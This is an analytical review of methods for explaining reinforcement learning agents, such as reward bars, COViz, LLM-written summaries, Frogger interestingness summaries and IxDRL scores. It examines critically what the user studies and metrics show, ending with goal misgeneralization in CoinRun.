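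One study used a simulated highway and included 127 people in the analysis; the other used Ms. Pac-Man and included 159. The highway cars earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-most lane. The Pac-Man agents gave different weights to normal pellets, power pellets and ghosts. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent. They saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS states, with or without a bar chart of the reward components.

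The bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies, however the states were selected. HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than random ones in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in the highway environment. When people had the bars, the method of selecting states made no significant difference overall. With saliency maps, by contrast, the choice of clips mattered more than the added information.

Choosing better states may still have helped with close calls. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. These were the shares of people who identified its priority correctly:

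- 55% with HIGHLIGHTS states and bars;
- 44% with random states and bars;
- 26% with HIGHLIGHTS videos;
- 18% with random videos.

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time, so the videos seem to have led people towards a wrong answer. In Ms. Pac-Man, one agent valued ghosts only slightly more than normal pellets. Even the best group identified this preference 31% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

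It is hard to say how much the bars themselves helped, because the groups with bars saw still images while the groups without bars watched short videos. Septon and colleagues chose still images because the bars change from state to state and are hard to read in a moving clip.

Second, the bars nearly show the answer. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers decided which priorities were correct from each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games, and the bars showed the same kind of Q-values. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. The task also covered only the agents' goals, not their competence.

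Participants' ratings did not reflect the improvement in accuracy. In the highway environment, neither confidence nor satisfaction differed between the groups. In Ms. Pac-Man, satisfaction averaged 4.93 out of 7 with random videos and between 5.34 and 5.39 in the other three groups. People who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos without bars were about as satisfied as people who saw bars, although they gave far fewer correct answers.

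### The outcome of the second-best action

Reward bars display what the agent expects from an action, which may differ from what would happen. COViz, a method from Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, runs the alternative in the simulator. It adapts DISAGREEMENTS, which compares two agents, to a single agent:

1. At each state, find the agent's best and second-best actions.
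2. Force the agent to take the second-best action, then let it follow its own policy for a few more steps (seven in the studies).
3. Return to the original state and continue with the best action.
4. Show both outcomes in one video, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have gone.

On the icy straight, the viewer would see the car drive on and leave the road, while the red rectangle slows down and arrives safely. Reward bars for the same state would show the mistaken estimate that led to this outcome, namely that the car would not crash. The developer can combine these displays only if the simulator can be returned to an earlier state.

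COViz produces an alternative for every state, so it also needs a way to choose which ones to show. Like DISAGREEMENTS, it scores each state by where the two paths end, but it uses only one agent's values:

importance = |V(end of chosen path) − V(end of alternative path)|

Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing states by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. But the highway cars usually corrected the forced action straight away, so the paths with and without it looked almost identical. The researchers suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future, because a single different action often has no lasting effect.

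The COViz studies used three highway cars with the same reward settings as three of the cars in the earlier study. Participants watched four scenarios for each car and said which of two rewards had more weight for that car. In the first COViz study, 115 people each saw one kind of display.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary clips alone | 31% | 5.40 |
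| COViz | 42% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than each of the other displays. COViz and reward bars did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than guessing, but this can only be right if participants had more than two answers to choose from, as in the study by Septon and colleagues.

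The group that saw plain clips had the fewest correct answers but gave the highest satisfaction ratings. The differences in satisfaction weren't significant, so the plain clips may not have been more satisfying, but the ratings alone would have given no reason to choose the combination.

In a second study, 49 people used all three new displays, each with a different car. The results were similar: 63% correct with the combination, 48% with bars and 40% with COViz. Participants always used the combination last, so practice may have helped, although the combination had done just as well in the first study, where nobody saw more than one display.

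Of these participants, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last. One called the combination too confusing. A developer choosing by these rankings would have picked COViz, which had the lowest accuracy of the three displays.

Amitai and colleagues also repeated the main study with randomly sampled states. All the displays helped when the state was informative. When it was not, participants who saw only COViz or only the reward bars did worse than chance, and only those who saw both did better than chance. Extra information about a state is of limited use when the agent's choice there matters little, which fits Huber and colleagues' finding that heat maps did little to make up for poor clips.

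### A written summary instead of clips

Text can supply frequencies that clips leave out, such as "The car crashed in all 10 icy episodes and in none of the 40 dry ones." The SySLLM method (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a large language model to write summaries of this kind from recorded episodes.

Hand-written rules turn each observation and action into a short description, such as how far away a key is and whether the agent turned left. The language model, GPT-4-turbo, then receives the descriptions from 50 episodes, the reward collected so far at each step, and instructions to look for patterns. It works only from these descriptions, so if they left out the road surface, its summary could report crashes but not connect them with ice.

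The model writes ten summaries of each agent. To choose one, the researchers convert each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, average the ten lists, and take the summary whose list is fifth closest to that average. They found that the closest summaries tended to be too general and the most distant ones too specific. The procedure picks a typical summary without checking its accuracy, so if most of the ten contain the same error, the chosen one probably will too.

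Admoni and colleagues compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, using a task in which the agent has to find a key and unlock a door within 70 steps. They used three agents:

- a goal-directed agent that sees everything in front of it and succeeds in 93% of episodes;
- a short-sighted agent that sees only a 3 × 3 area and succeeds in 77%;
- a random agent that never succeeded in 500 test episodes.

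After exclusions, 192 people took part. In the first task, they watched two minutes of full episodes of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent, then read the text summary and watched the video summary of the same agent. Afterwards, 75.5% considered the text better for understanding the agent's behaviour. Participants also rated the text higher on all eight questions, including whether the summary was clear, complete and accurate.

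In the second task, each participant received only one kind of summary and had to match it to the right agent, choosing from three short videos. On this objective measure, the advantage of text disappeared. Both groups did better than guessing, but they did not differ significantly for any of the three agents, and the odds ratios (0.58, 0.76 and 1.39) did not all favor the same group.

That isn't enough to conclude that text and video work equally well. An odds ratio of 0.58 is the difference between 80% and 70% correct, which would matter in practice, and a study with roughly 100 people per group can easily miss it. Still, people strongly preferred text without a comparable gain in accuracy. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

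Several participants wrote that the video left them to interpret what they saw, while the text told them why the agent acted as it did, which may explain why they liked the text. One believed the text had revealed some of the agent's code, such as a rule to turn right at every wall. But the language model had no access to the agent's network or Q-values. It inferred the rule from descriptions of what the agent did, much as a viewer would from a video, and the text presented that inference as fact.

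To check for false statements, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video per agent and write their own summaries. On average, the model's text covered 81% of the experts' points, and the experts agreed with 82% of the model's points, with partial matches counting half. All three experts rejected some points, including the claim that an agent frequently checks for walls in its path. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model rarely invented content. But the experts had seen only a few of the 50 episodes, so they could neither confirm nor rule out most statements about the full set.

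The paper prints the full summary of the goal-directed agent, and comparing it with the recorded facts reveals several problems. The summary refers to 70 episodes, but the researchers logged 50. The number probably comes from the instructions, which mention the limit of 70 steps per episode. This error does little harm, and a current language model might well avoid it.

More seriously, the summary says the goal-directed agent has a limited range of vision, when it can see every square in front of it. The instructions may have encouraged this mistake by telling the model to work out the agent's field of vision and warning that the agent might not see the whole grid. The summary of the short-sighted agent makes much the same claim, correctly, so a reader would learn nothing about the main difference between the two agents. The first summary also recommends expanding the goal-directed agent's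 field of vision, which would lead a developer to work on a problem the agent doesn't have.

The summary also leaves out how often the agent fails, although the instructions were to include figures such as success rates. An agent that succeeds 93% of the time would fail in about three or four of 50 episodes. The summary describes none of these failures and reports no evidence that the agent ever gets stuck. A reader would get a fair idea of how the agent usually behaves, but not of where it fails.

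Admoni and colleagues propose attaching clips to each pattern the model describes, so that readers can check the text against recorded behaviour. This would help only if the tool also searched for clips that contradict the text. A clip of the agent walking up to a nearby key would seem to confirm a claim that it has limited vision, but a clip of it turning towards a key across the room would refute that claim.

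## The Frogger study: which moments lead to correct judgements

HIGHLIGHTS selects clips only by how much the choice of action seems to matter. Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether other kinds of moments would give viewers a better idea of an agent's strengths and weaknesses. They made eleven kinds of video summary for three Frogger agents, asked viewers where each agent struggled and how good it was, and compared the answers with 2,000 recorded games per agent.

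### Seven kinds of moment

While an agent plays, the tool counts how often it visits each state, which action it takes there and which state comes next. It combines these counts with the agent's value estimates to find seven kinds of moment:

- **Frequent and infrequent states** are the ones the agent visited most and least often.
- **Certain and uncertain execution** refers to states where the agent nearly always took the same action, or spread its choices over several.
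- **Maxima and minima** are states whose value V is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state the agent has reached from them in one step.
- **Sequences** are likely paths from a minimum to a maximum.

The certainty score is the entropy of the agent's past actions in a state, divided by the largest entropy possible:

evenness = −Σₐ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

Here p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent took action a, and N is the number of actions (four in Frogger). The score is 0 if the frog always moved in the same direction and 1 if it moved in each direction equally often.

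The counts come from 2,000 training games as well as the 2,000 test games. A state can therefore rank as uncertain because the agent tried every action there during training, even if the trained agent always takes the same one. Sequeira and Gervasio included the training games because they wanted clips of the trained agent in situations it had found hard to learn. But a viewer can't tell from such a clip whether the agent is still unsure.

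Minima can be misleading too. Sequeira and Gervasio describe them as adverse situations that the agent wants to avoid, but their best agent's minima included the starting position just after a frog had reached its goal. That position is a minimum only because every next state has a value at least as high, not because anything bad is happening. The same agent's maxima were more intuitive, showing the frog on a log with a lilypad, its goal, directly ahead.

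To find a sequence, the tool starts at a minimum and finds the most likely path to each maximum. It then multiplies each path's likelihood by the value of the state where it ends, and keeps the path with the highest score. For example, a path with a likelihood of 0.2 that ends at a value of 5,000 would score 1,000, so the tool would choose it over a path with a likelihood of 0.8 that ends at a value of 1,000, which would score 800.

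Frequency has an advantage over importance scores because it doesn't depend on the agent's value estimates. The icy-road car has the wrong Q-values on ice, so HIGHLIGHTS leaves out the icy straight. If only 2% of roads were icy, clips of infrequent states might well include an icy road.

However, counting visits only works if the same states recur. The Frogger agents each encountered between 194 and 390 distinct states, whereas a camera image almost never repeats exactly. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which adapts the approach to neural networks, acknowledges that the earlier system worked only with tabular agents, which store a separate value for every state and action.

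### Three agents with known weaknesses

In this version of Frogger, the player moves frogs one at a time across a road and then over a river by jumping on logs. Getting two frogs onto lilypads completes a level, and the cars and logs then speed up. The player has three lives and loses one if a car hits the frog, if the frog falls in the river or drifts off the screen on a log, or if the player makes 100 moves without finishing the level. A game lasts at most 300 moves.

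Each agent's state consists only of the nearest thing in each of four directions, such as a car, a log or water. The agents earn 5,000 points for reaching a lilypad. They lose 1 point for every step and 200 for a death, with an additional penalty for losing the last life.

Sequeira and Gervasio built three agents with different characteristics:

- The **optimized** agent sees cars at a moderate distance, which the researchers tuned for good performance.
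- The **high-vision** agent sees cars from much farther away. That sounds like an advantage, but its state doesn't record how far away a car is, so it probably can't tell a distant car from a dangerous one. It is very cautious on the road and often runs out of moves.
- The **fear-water** agent has the same vision as the optimized one but loses 10,000 points when it dies in the river. It learns to cross the road and then refuses to jump onto the logs.

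The table gives their results over the 2,000 test games. The last column is the total number of lives lost divided by 2,000.

| Agent | Mean level reached | River deaths | Car deaths | Lives lost to the move limit | Lives lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 ± 0.7 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 1.73 |
| High-vision | 2.0 ± 0.4 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 2.16 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 3.00 |

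The fear-water agent stayed on level 1 and lost all three lives in every game. The rules nearly guarantee this for an agent that never reaches a lilypad, because each life lasts at most 100 moves and a game lasts up to 300. This lack of variation causes a problem later in the analysis.

### What viewers saw and answered

Six of the eleven summaries showed four clips of a single kind, such as four maxima. Three combined opposites, for example two frequent and two infrequent states. Another, called All, had one clip of each of the six kinds. The last showed a single sequence of up to 80 steps. The clips in the other summaries each lasted 21 steps, or about five seconds. When the tool had more candidates than it needed, it favoured clips from moments with different game scores. Sequeira and Gervasio removed the level, score and remaining lives from the picture.

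The researchers recruited 82 people through Mechanical Turk and paid them $7.50 each. Participants read the rules and took a five-question quiz. The researchers excluded five people who got two or fewer answers right or finished the survey in under six minutes, which left 77.

Each participant saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, chosen at random, so between 36 and 50 people judged each kind. For every kind, they watched videos of all three agents side by side and answered five questions:

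- In which regions of the screen does each player spend more time?
- In which regions does each player need more practice?
- Is the player capable of reaching advanced levels?
- Does the player need help to be better at the game?
- How confident are you in your answers?

The instructions asked for a judgement of how each player performs in general, beyond the moments in the clips.

Participants thought they were watching human players and that each part of the survey showed three new ones, but every part showed the same three agents. Telling participants that the players were new stopped them from carrying over what they had learned from an earlier summary. Sequeira and Gervasio regard the belief in human players as a strength, because it made the answers independent of what people think about reinforcement learning. But it also limits what we can learn from the study about trust in machines.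 Viewers who see a human player cross a busy road may assume that the player can also jump onto a log, but they might not assume this of a program.

A bigger gap is that no group saw random clips or HIGHLIGHTS clips as a baseline, so the study can compare the eleven summaries with each other but can't show whether any is better than random clips.

### Turning answers into distances

The answer key included the deaths in each region, the mean level reached and, for the question about needing help, the number of lives lost per game. Sequeira and Gervasio then had to measure how far the answers were from these facts, which is awkward because a rating from 1 to 5 and a number of lives have different units.

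For the questions about regions, they converted both the answers and the recorded figures into shares that add up to 1, and compared these with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

H is the entropy in bits and M is the average of the two distributions. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose an agent dies only in the river. The divergence is 0 if viewers put all their weight on the river, 0.31 if they split it evenly between river and road, and 1 if they put it all on the road.

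They used the same measure to check whether viewers understood how the three agents compare. They converted the agents' average ratings into three shares and did the same with the agents' average results.

The conversion can exaggerate small differences in ratings. It uses a Boltzmann distribution, which gives each agent a weight proportional to exp(x/T), where x is its average rating and T is a setting called the temperature. If two agents average 4 and 3, the better one gets 73% of the total weight when T is 1 and more than 99.99% when T is 0.1. Sequeira and Gervasio don't give their temperature, but it must have been fairly low. At a temperature of 1, no average ratings between 1 and 5 could produce a divergence above about 0.82 on the question about advanced levels, and the highest value they report is 0.92.

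A high divergence may therefore mean that viewers ranked two agents in the wrong order by a small margin, rather than that they badly misjudged either one.

### Which summaries came closest

No summary worked for every agent and every question. The table lists four sets of divergences, where 0 is a perfect match. The last two columns cover the comparison of all three agents.

| Summary | Where the optimized agent needs practice | Where the high-vision agent needs practice | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
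|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
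| All | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The same type of clip could be the best choice for one agent and the worst for another. The mix of maxima and minima led to the most accurate answers about where the high-vision agent needs practice, but the least accurate for the optimized agent. Infrequent states led to the most accurate answers for the optimized agent and the least accurate for the high-vision agent.

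The agents' habits may explain the result for infrequent states. The high-vision agent spends much of its time on the road, and some of its rarest states occur when it is on a log near the left edge of the river. A viewer who sees only rare states may therefore see a frog riding logs and conclude that it is a good player.

Viewers who saw frequent states matched the facts perfectly on "can reach advanced levels" (0.00) and badly on "needs help" (0.73). Both values could come from a single mistaken belief, that the optimized agent was the best and the high-vision agent the worst. The optimized agent is far ahead on levels, so after the conversion it has nearly all the weight, and viewers with this belief would do very well on the first question because the order of the other two agents hardly matters. On lives lost, the fear-water agent has most of the weight, so the same viewers would do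 poorly on the second question.

Sequeira and Gervasio attribute most of the 0.73 to the high-vision and fear-water agents. The high-vision agent's frequent states show it on the road among cars, where it could easily look like the weakest player.

The mix of frequent and infrequent states was the most reliable, with no value above 0.06 in the table. It did worse on the question of where agents spend their time, with divergences of 0.30 for the high-vision agent and 0.50 for the fear-water agent. Still, its success makes sense because frequent states show what the agent usually does, and infrequent ones show some of what the viewer would otherwise miss.

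The summary with one clip of every kind did poorly on most measures, even though it had six clips and most of the others had four. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety confused people, and that clips of rare or uncertain situations made the agents look worse than they were. They propose adding a short description of what each clip is meant to show. This might help a good deal, because viewers who don't know that a clip shows a rare event have no reason to discount it.

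The single sequence did well considering it was one continuous clip, and Sequeira and Gervasio recommend it when viewers have little time. But a sequence could last up to 80 steps, and four ordinary clips total 84, so it may not have saved much time in the study.

Statistical tests support the claim that the choice of clips changed people's answers. For the optimized and high-vision agents, the kind of summary accounted for 32% to 40% of the variation in ratings of level and need for help. For the fear-water agent, it accounted for only 7%, presumably because its behaviour looks much the same in every clip.

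Clips of minima and uncertain states changed the ratings the most, which Sequeira and Gervasio take as evidence that summaries should include difficult moments. But those clips didn't necessarily make people more accurate. In the comparison of the three agents, minima alone gave 0.51 and 0.53, among the worst values in the table.

The paper doesn't test whether one summary led to significantly more accurate answers than another. With about 42 viewers per summary and so many comparisons, some of the low divergences could be due to chance. The study also appears to have used one video for each agent and kind of summary. A single clip seems to have misled viewers in Amitai and Amir's later Frogger study, so a different set of infrequent states might have given quite different results.

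Viewers' confidence did not differ significantly between summaries (p = 0.047, where Sequeira and Gervasio required p < 0.01). Viewers were most confident with the sequence and least confident with the summary containing every kind of clip (p = 0.00075 for the difference). There are 55 pairs of summaries, so if this p-value is not already corrected for the number of comparisons, the corrected value is about 0.04. Viewers therefore had at most a slight sense that the mixed summary was hard to judge. Those who saw infrequent states seem to have had no similar sense, although their answers about advanced levels were the least accurate.

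### Why one agent always scores near 1

Sequeira and Gervasio also checked the ratings of each agent separately, but one part of this analysis does not work. They rescaled the ratings and the recorded results to a range of 0 to 1, treated each as a normal distribution (a bell curve), and measured the Hellinger distance between the two curves. This distance is 0 when the curves are the same and approaches 1 as their overlap disappears.

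For the fear-water agent, the distance was 0.99 on "can reach advanced levels" with all eleven summaries. On "needs help" it was 0.98 with one summary and 0.99 with the other ten. The agent's lack of variation would produce values like these even if viewers were right on average, so the distances don't show that viewers misunderstood the agent.

Nishiyama (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance*, gives the formula for two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

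H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The exponential term measures how far apart the means are. If viewers are right on average, it equals 1 and has no effect on H. The square root depends only on the two spreads. If one of them is zero, the square root is zero and H is 1, whatever the means are.

If viewers are exactly right on average and their rescaled ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, the distance depends only on how much the agent's results vary from game to game.

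| Standard deviation of the agent's results | Hellinger distance when viewers are right on average |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.0625 | 0.56 |
| 0.025 | 0.74 |
| 0.0025 | 0.93 |
| 0.00025 | 0.98 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

The fear-water agent belongs in the last row. It lost 6,000 lives in 2,000 games with three lives each, so there was no variation. The formula should therefore give exactly 1, but Sequeira and Gervasio report 0.98 and 0.99 without explaining why. Their program may have replaced the zero with a very small number to avoid an error.

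Small differences between these values also can't be used to distinguish good summaries from bad ones. In the row with a distance of 0.98, if viewers' average rating were wrong by half the length of the scale, a serious misjudgement, the distance would rise only from 0.977 to 0.992.

Boumaza, Santagostini and colleagues warn of this problem in *Hellinger distance between Gaussian densities given their parameters*, the manual page for a statistics program, where they tell users to disregard the result if one of the variances is zero. The problem arises partly from assuming that the distributions are bell curves. Nishiyama proves that, without this assumption, two distributions with the same mean can be arbitrarily close even if their variances differ.

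The comparison of the three agents uses only averages, so it doesn't have this problem, and it leads to a very different conclusion about the same ratings. With the sequence summary, the Hellinger distance for the fear-water agent's need for help is 0.99, which suggests that viewers were almost completely wrong. But the divergence for the three agents together is 0.02, and the fear-water agent has the most weight in that comparison, so viewers apparently recognised that it needed the most help.

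So the distances of 0.98 and 0.99 don't show whether viewers judged the fear-water agent correctly. The broader finding that no summary suits every agent still stands, because it also holds for the other two agents. For example, clips of maxima gave the lowest distance for the optimized agent on "can reach advanced levels" (0.27) and one of the highest for the high-vision agent (0.95).

Those two agents' distances also need some caution. The formula compares the spread of viewers' ratings with the spread of an agent's results, and there is no reason these should match. If every viewer correctly gave nearly the same rating to an agent whose results vary widely, the distance would be large, and it would be smaller if the viewers disagreed more.

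The discrete version of the distance would suit five-point ratings better. ParaMonte's *pm_distanceHellinger Module Reference*, the documentation of a software library, gives the formula H² = 1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where H is the distance and pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of category i in the two distributions. Suppose the correct answer for the fear-water agent on "can reach advanced levels" is "strongly disagree". If 64% of viewers chose it, the distance would be 0.45, and if 4% did, it would be 0.89. Unlike the original values, these would distinguish a good summary from a bad one.

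Someone would still have to decide which rating is correct for an agent that reaches level 4.6 on average, and viewers had no definition of an advanced level. Reporting how many viewers put the three agents in the right order would be simpler and would make the results easier to compare with those of other studies. Gyevnar and Towers want standardised benchmarks that make such comparisons possible.

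### When the answer key is wrong

The fear-water agent also had high divergences on the question about practice, from 0.44 to 0.80. These come from the answer key, not from variance. The key counts deaths in each region, and the agent never died in the river because it never jumped in. So a viewer who said it needed practice there would have moved the group's answer further from the key.

Yet this is arguably the right answer. Sequeira and Gervasio write that the agent struggles most with jumping onto logs, and they criticise the summaries for giving the impression that it needs practice everywhere. The agent loses its lives to cars and the move limit because it won't go on to the river. The answer key is based on where the agent fails, but a viewer asked about practice will probably think of the skill it lacks.

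The key also leaves out lives lost to the move limit, which account for 70% of the high-vision agent's losses. A viewer who noticed this agent's main weakness, that it waits too long, therefore noticed something the key doesn't count.

Sequeira and Gervasio also had a way to find the fear-water agent's fault that they left out of the user study. Their tool can compare an agent's maxima with a list of goals the designer supplies. All the maxima of the optimized and high-vision agents had a lilypad directly ahead, as they should. None of the fear-water agent's three maxima did, and in the one it valued most, the frog had water in front of it and a car behind. A developer could use this check to discover, without showing anyone a clip, that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

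## IxDRL: replaying episodes and sorting them by score

The Frogger tool counted how often an agent visited each state, which doesn't work when almost every camera image is new. IxDRL, a toolkit published by Sequeira and Gervasio in 2023, calculates its scores from the agent's neural networks instead. It also leaves more of the choice to viewers, who get all the recorded episodes, scores for every step, and a way to sort the episodes by those scores. Whether they watch the right episodes depends on what the scores measure and how the tool sorts the episodes.

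### From a trained policy to seven scores

The developer runs the trained agent many times from different starting conditions. IxDRL converts each step of the recorded traces into seven interestingness scores, all meant to lie between −1 and 1.

| Score | Formula at step t | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2V₀₁(sₜ) − 1 | The agent expects a lot of reward from here, compared with the rest of the sample |
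| Confidence | 1 − 2J | The policy puts nearly all its probability on one action |
| Goal conduciveness | sin(arctan(100 × slope of V₀₁)) | The agent's value estimate is rising quickly |
| Incongruity | (rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)) / reward range | Things went better than the agent had estimated |
| Riskiness | 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1 | The likeliest action is far ahead of the second |
| Stochasticity | Average over actions of 1 − 4 × abs(D − 0.5) | The agent expects widely varying outcomes |
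| Familiarity | 1 − (2/K²) Σ d(sⁱ, sʲ) | Several networks predict nearly the same next state |

V₀₁ is the agent's value estimate, rescaled so that the lowest value in all the traces is 0 and the highest is 1. J is the same evenness measure as in the Frogger tool, but IxDRL applies it to the policy's current action probabilities instead of to past actions. The two largest of these probabilities are p₁ and p₂. The reward is r, and the discount factor is γ.

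Goal conduciveness uses the value estimates from a few recent steps. If the rescaled value climbs by 0.01 per step, the score is 0.71. If it falls by 0.05 per step, the score is −0.98, and a fall ten times as steep lowers it only to −1.00. The score is therefore good at detecting a decline but poor at measuring how steep it is.

Incongruity compares what the agent expected with what it got. On the icy straight, the simulated car from the earlier examples logs a value of 8, then leaves the road and receives a reward of −11. No more reward follows, so the error is −11 + 0 − 8 = −19 (with no discounting). Rewards in the example range from −11 to 9, so dividing the error by the range of 20 gives a score of −0.95. The signal is very clear if the trace includes the final step, but it comes only after the car has crashed.

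Stochasticity can only be measured for an agent that models the uncertainty in its environment. The formula in the table is for networks that predict a discrete distribution of returns for each action, and D measures how dispersed that distribution is. (For continuous distributions, IxDRL replaces D with a coefficient of variation.) D is 0 if the network assigns all the probability to one return, about 0.5 if it spreads the probability evenly over all returns, and 1 if it splits the probability equally between the lowest and highest returns. The formula as printed gives almost the top score to the even spread and −1 to the other two cases, so an equal split between the lowest and highest returns would look as predictable as a single certain return.

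Measuring familiarity requires K networks, each trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience to predict the next state, and d is the distance between two of their predictions. This score is the most likely to reveal the ice before the crash, because networks trained on few icy roads will often make different predictions about what happens on one. But only agents that learn a model of their environment have such networks.

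For agents with Q-values, Sequeira and Gervasio recommend measuring riskiness by the gap between the best and worst action, the same measure that HIGHLIGHTS uses. The formula in the table is a substitute for agents that learn action probabilities directly. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest it can help find situations where one action is particularly undesirable, but it doesn't use the probability of the least likely action. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 and 0, riskiness is −0.98 even though the agent never chooses the fourth action.

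The substitute also measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, which may have little to do with how many points it would lose by choosing another. A car that has a 99% probability of driving on along the dry straight has a riskiness of 0.96, although it would lose only 1 point by braking there.

### A clear favourite with low confidence

Suppose an agent gives its four actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. It takes the first action seven times as often as any other, so most people would call it fairly confident. Its confidence score is negative:

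1. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94.
2. The largest possible entropy with four actions is ln 4 = 1.386, so J = 0.94/1.386 = 0.68.
3. Confidence is 1 − 2 × 0.68 = −0.36.

The three unlikely actions contribute nearly three-quarters of the entropy because the remaining 30% of the probability is spread over them as evenly as possible. The scale is also strict because it puts 0 at half the maximum entropy. If the other three actions are equally likely, the favourite needs a probability of about 0.81 to score 0.

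Riskiness for the same step is 2(0.7 − 0.1) − 1 = 0.2. If the most likely action stays at 0.7 but one other action gets all of the remaining 0.3, confidence rises to 0.12 because only two actions are possible, while riskiness falls to −0.2 because the top two probabilities are closer. The two scores therefore rank these situations in opposite orders.

The confidence value is more useful for comparing steps of the same agent than on its own. For example, it would be a mistake to read a confidence of −0.36 as a sign that the agent doesn't know what to do.

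### Sorting by the mean or the minimum

IxDRL's graphical tool plays replays of the recorded traces and displays the plots that the toolkit produces along the way. The user can also choose a score and sort the traces by its mean. This is convenient with 1,000 traces, but a mean can hide exactly the step a developer is looking for. Take two traces of ten steps each:

| Trace | Confidence | Mean | Minimum |
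|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 at every step | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 at nine steps, −0.9 at one | 0.36 | −0.9 |

A developer looking for problems would watch trace A first because it has the lower mean, but nothing unusual happens in it. Trace B contains by far the worst of the twenty steps. Sorting by the minimum instead of the mean puts B first.

The problem gets worse in longer episodes. One group of Breakout episodes in the IxDRL study averaged about 2,900 steps. In an episode that long, a drop from 0.5 to −0.9 at a single step would lower the mean by about 0.0005. Incongruity errors can also cancel out, because they can be positive or negative. A trace with one score of 0.9 and another of −0.9 would have the same mean as a trace with no surprises.

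Sorting by the minimum also has weaknesses. Longer episodes are more likely to include a very low score, and the lowest score may be harmless. In Hopper, where the agent controls a one-legged robot, Sequeira and Gervasio found that confidence in moving the foot joint was lowest in mid-air, when the foot has little effect. Sorting by the minimum could easily put episodes of ordinary hopping at the top of the list.

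It might be better to count unusual steps. IxDRL already detects these elsewhere in its analysis using the interquartile range, the distance between the lower and upper quartiles of a score. The usual rule flags anything more than 1.5 times this range below the lower quartile. For the twenty steps of A and B, the quartiles are 0.2 and 0.5, so the cut-off is −0.25 and the rule flags only the step that scored −0.9. Sequeira and Gervasio don't describe a way to sort traces by these flags, but adding one would take little work.

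Value scores also depend on which other traces are in the sample. Suppose the agent's values run from 4 to 8. A state worth 6 is halfway between them and scores 0. If the developer adds one trace containing a state worth −8, the state worth 6 now scores 0.75, even though neither that state nor the agent has changed. This doesn't affect the order of traces within one sample, because all the scores are rescaled in the same way, but it makes comparisons between samples unreliable.

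Relying on the sample's lowest and highest values also complicates using the scores live. Sequeira and Gervasio restricted the scores to data available up to the current step, so that IxDRL could alert an operator while the agent is running. But the lowest and highest values are known only once the sample is complete, so a live version would have to take the range from earlier episodes.

### Agents that are confident and wrong

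None of the seven scores measures whether the agent is doing the right thing. Suppose the car drives on with 99% probability both on the dry straight, where it is about to arrive, and on the icy straight, where it is heading for a crash. Its confidence is 0.84 and its riskiness 0.96 on both. Its value score is also the same, because it logs a value of 8 on each.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced real agents with this kind of fault. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently.

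They also found that the network estimating value had learned to associate reward with a location, so the value score would probably keep rising as the agent left the coin behind.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent like this becomes uncertain when it meets the misplaced coin. The researchers let the agent ask an expert agent for the next action whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold, and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's output over actions, including entropy, which is also the basis of IxDRL's confidence score.

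The agent rarely asked for help at the coin and asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Using any of the five measures to decide when to ask worked better than never asking, but asking at random moments worked significantly better than using any of them.

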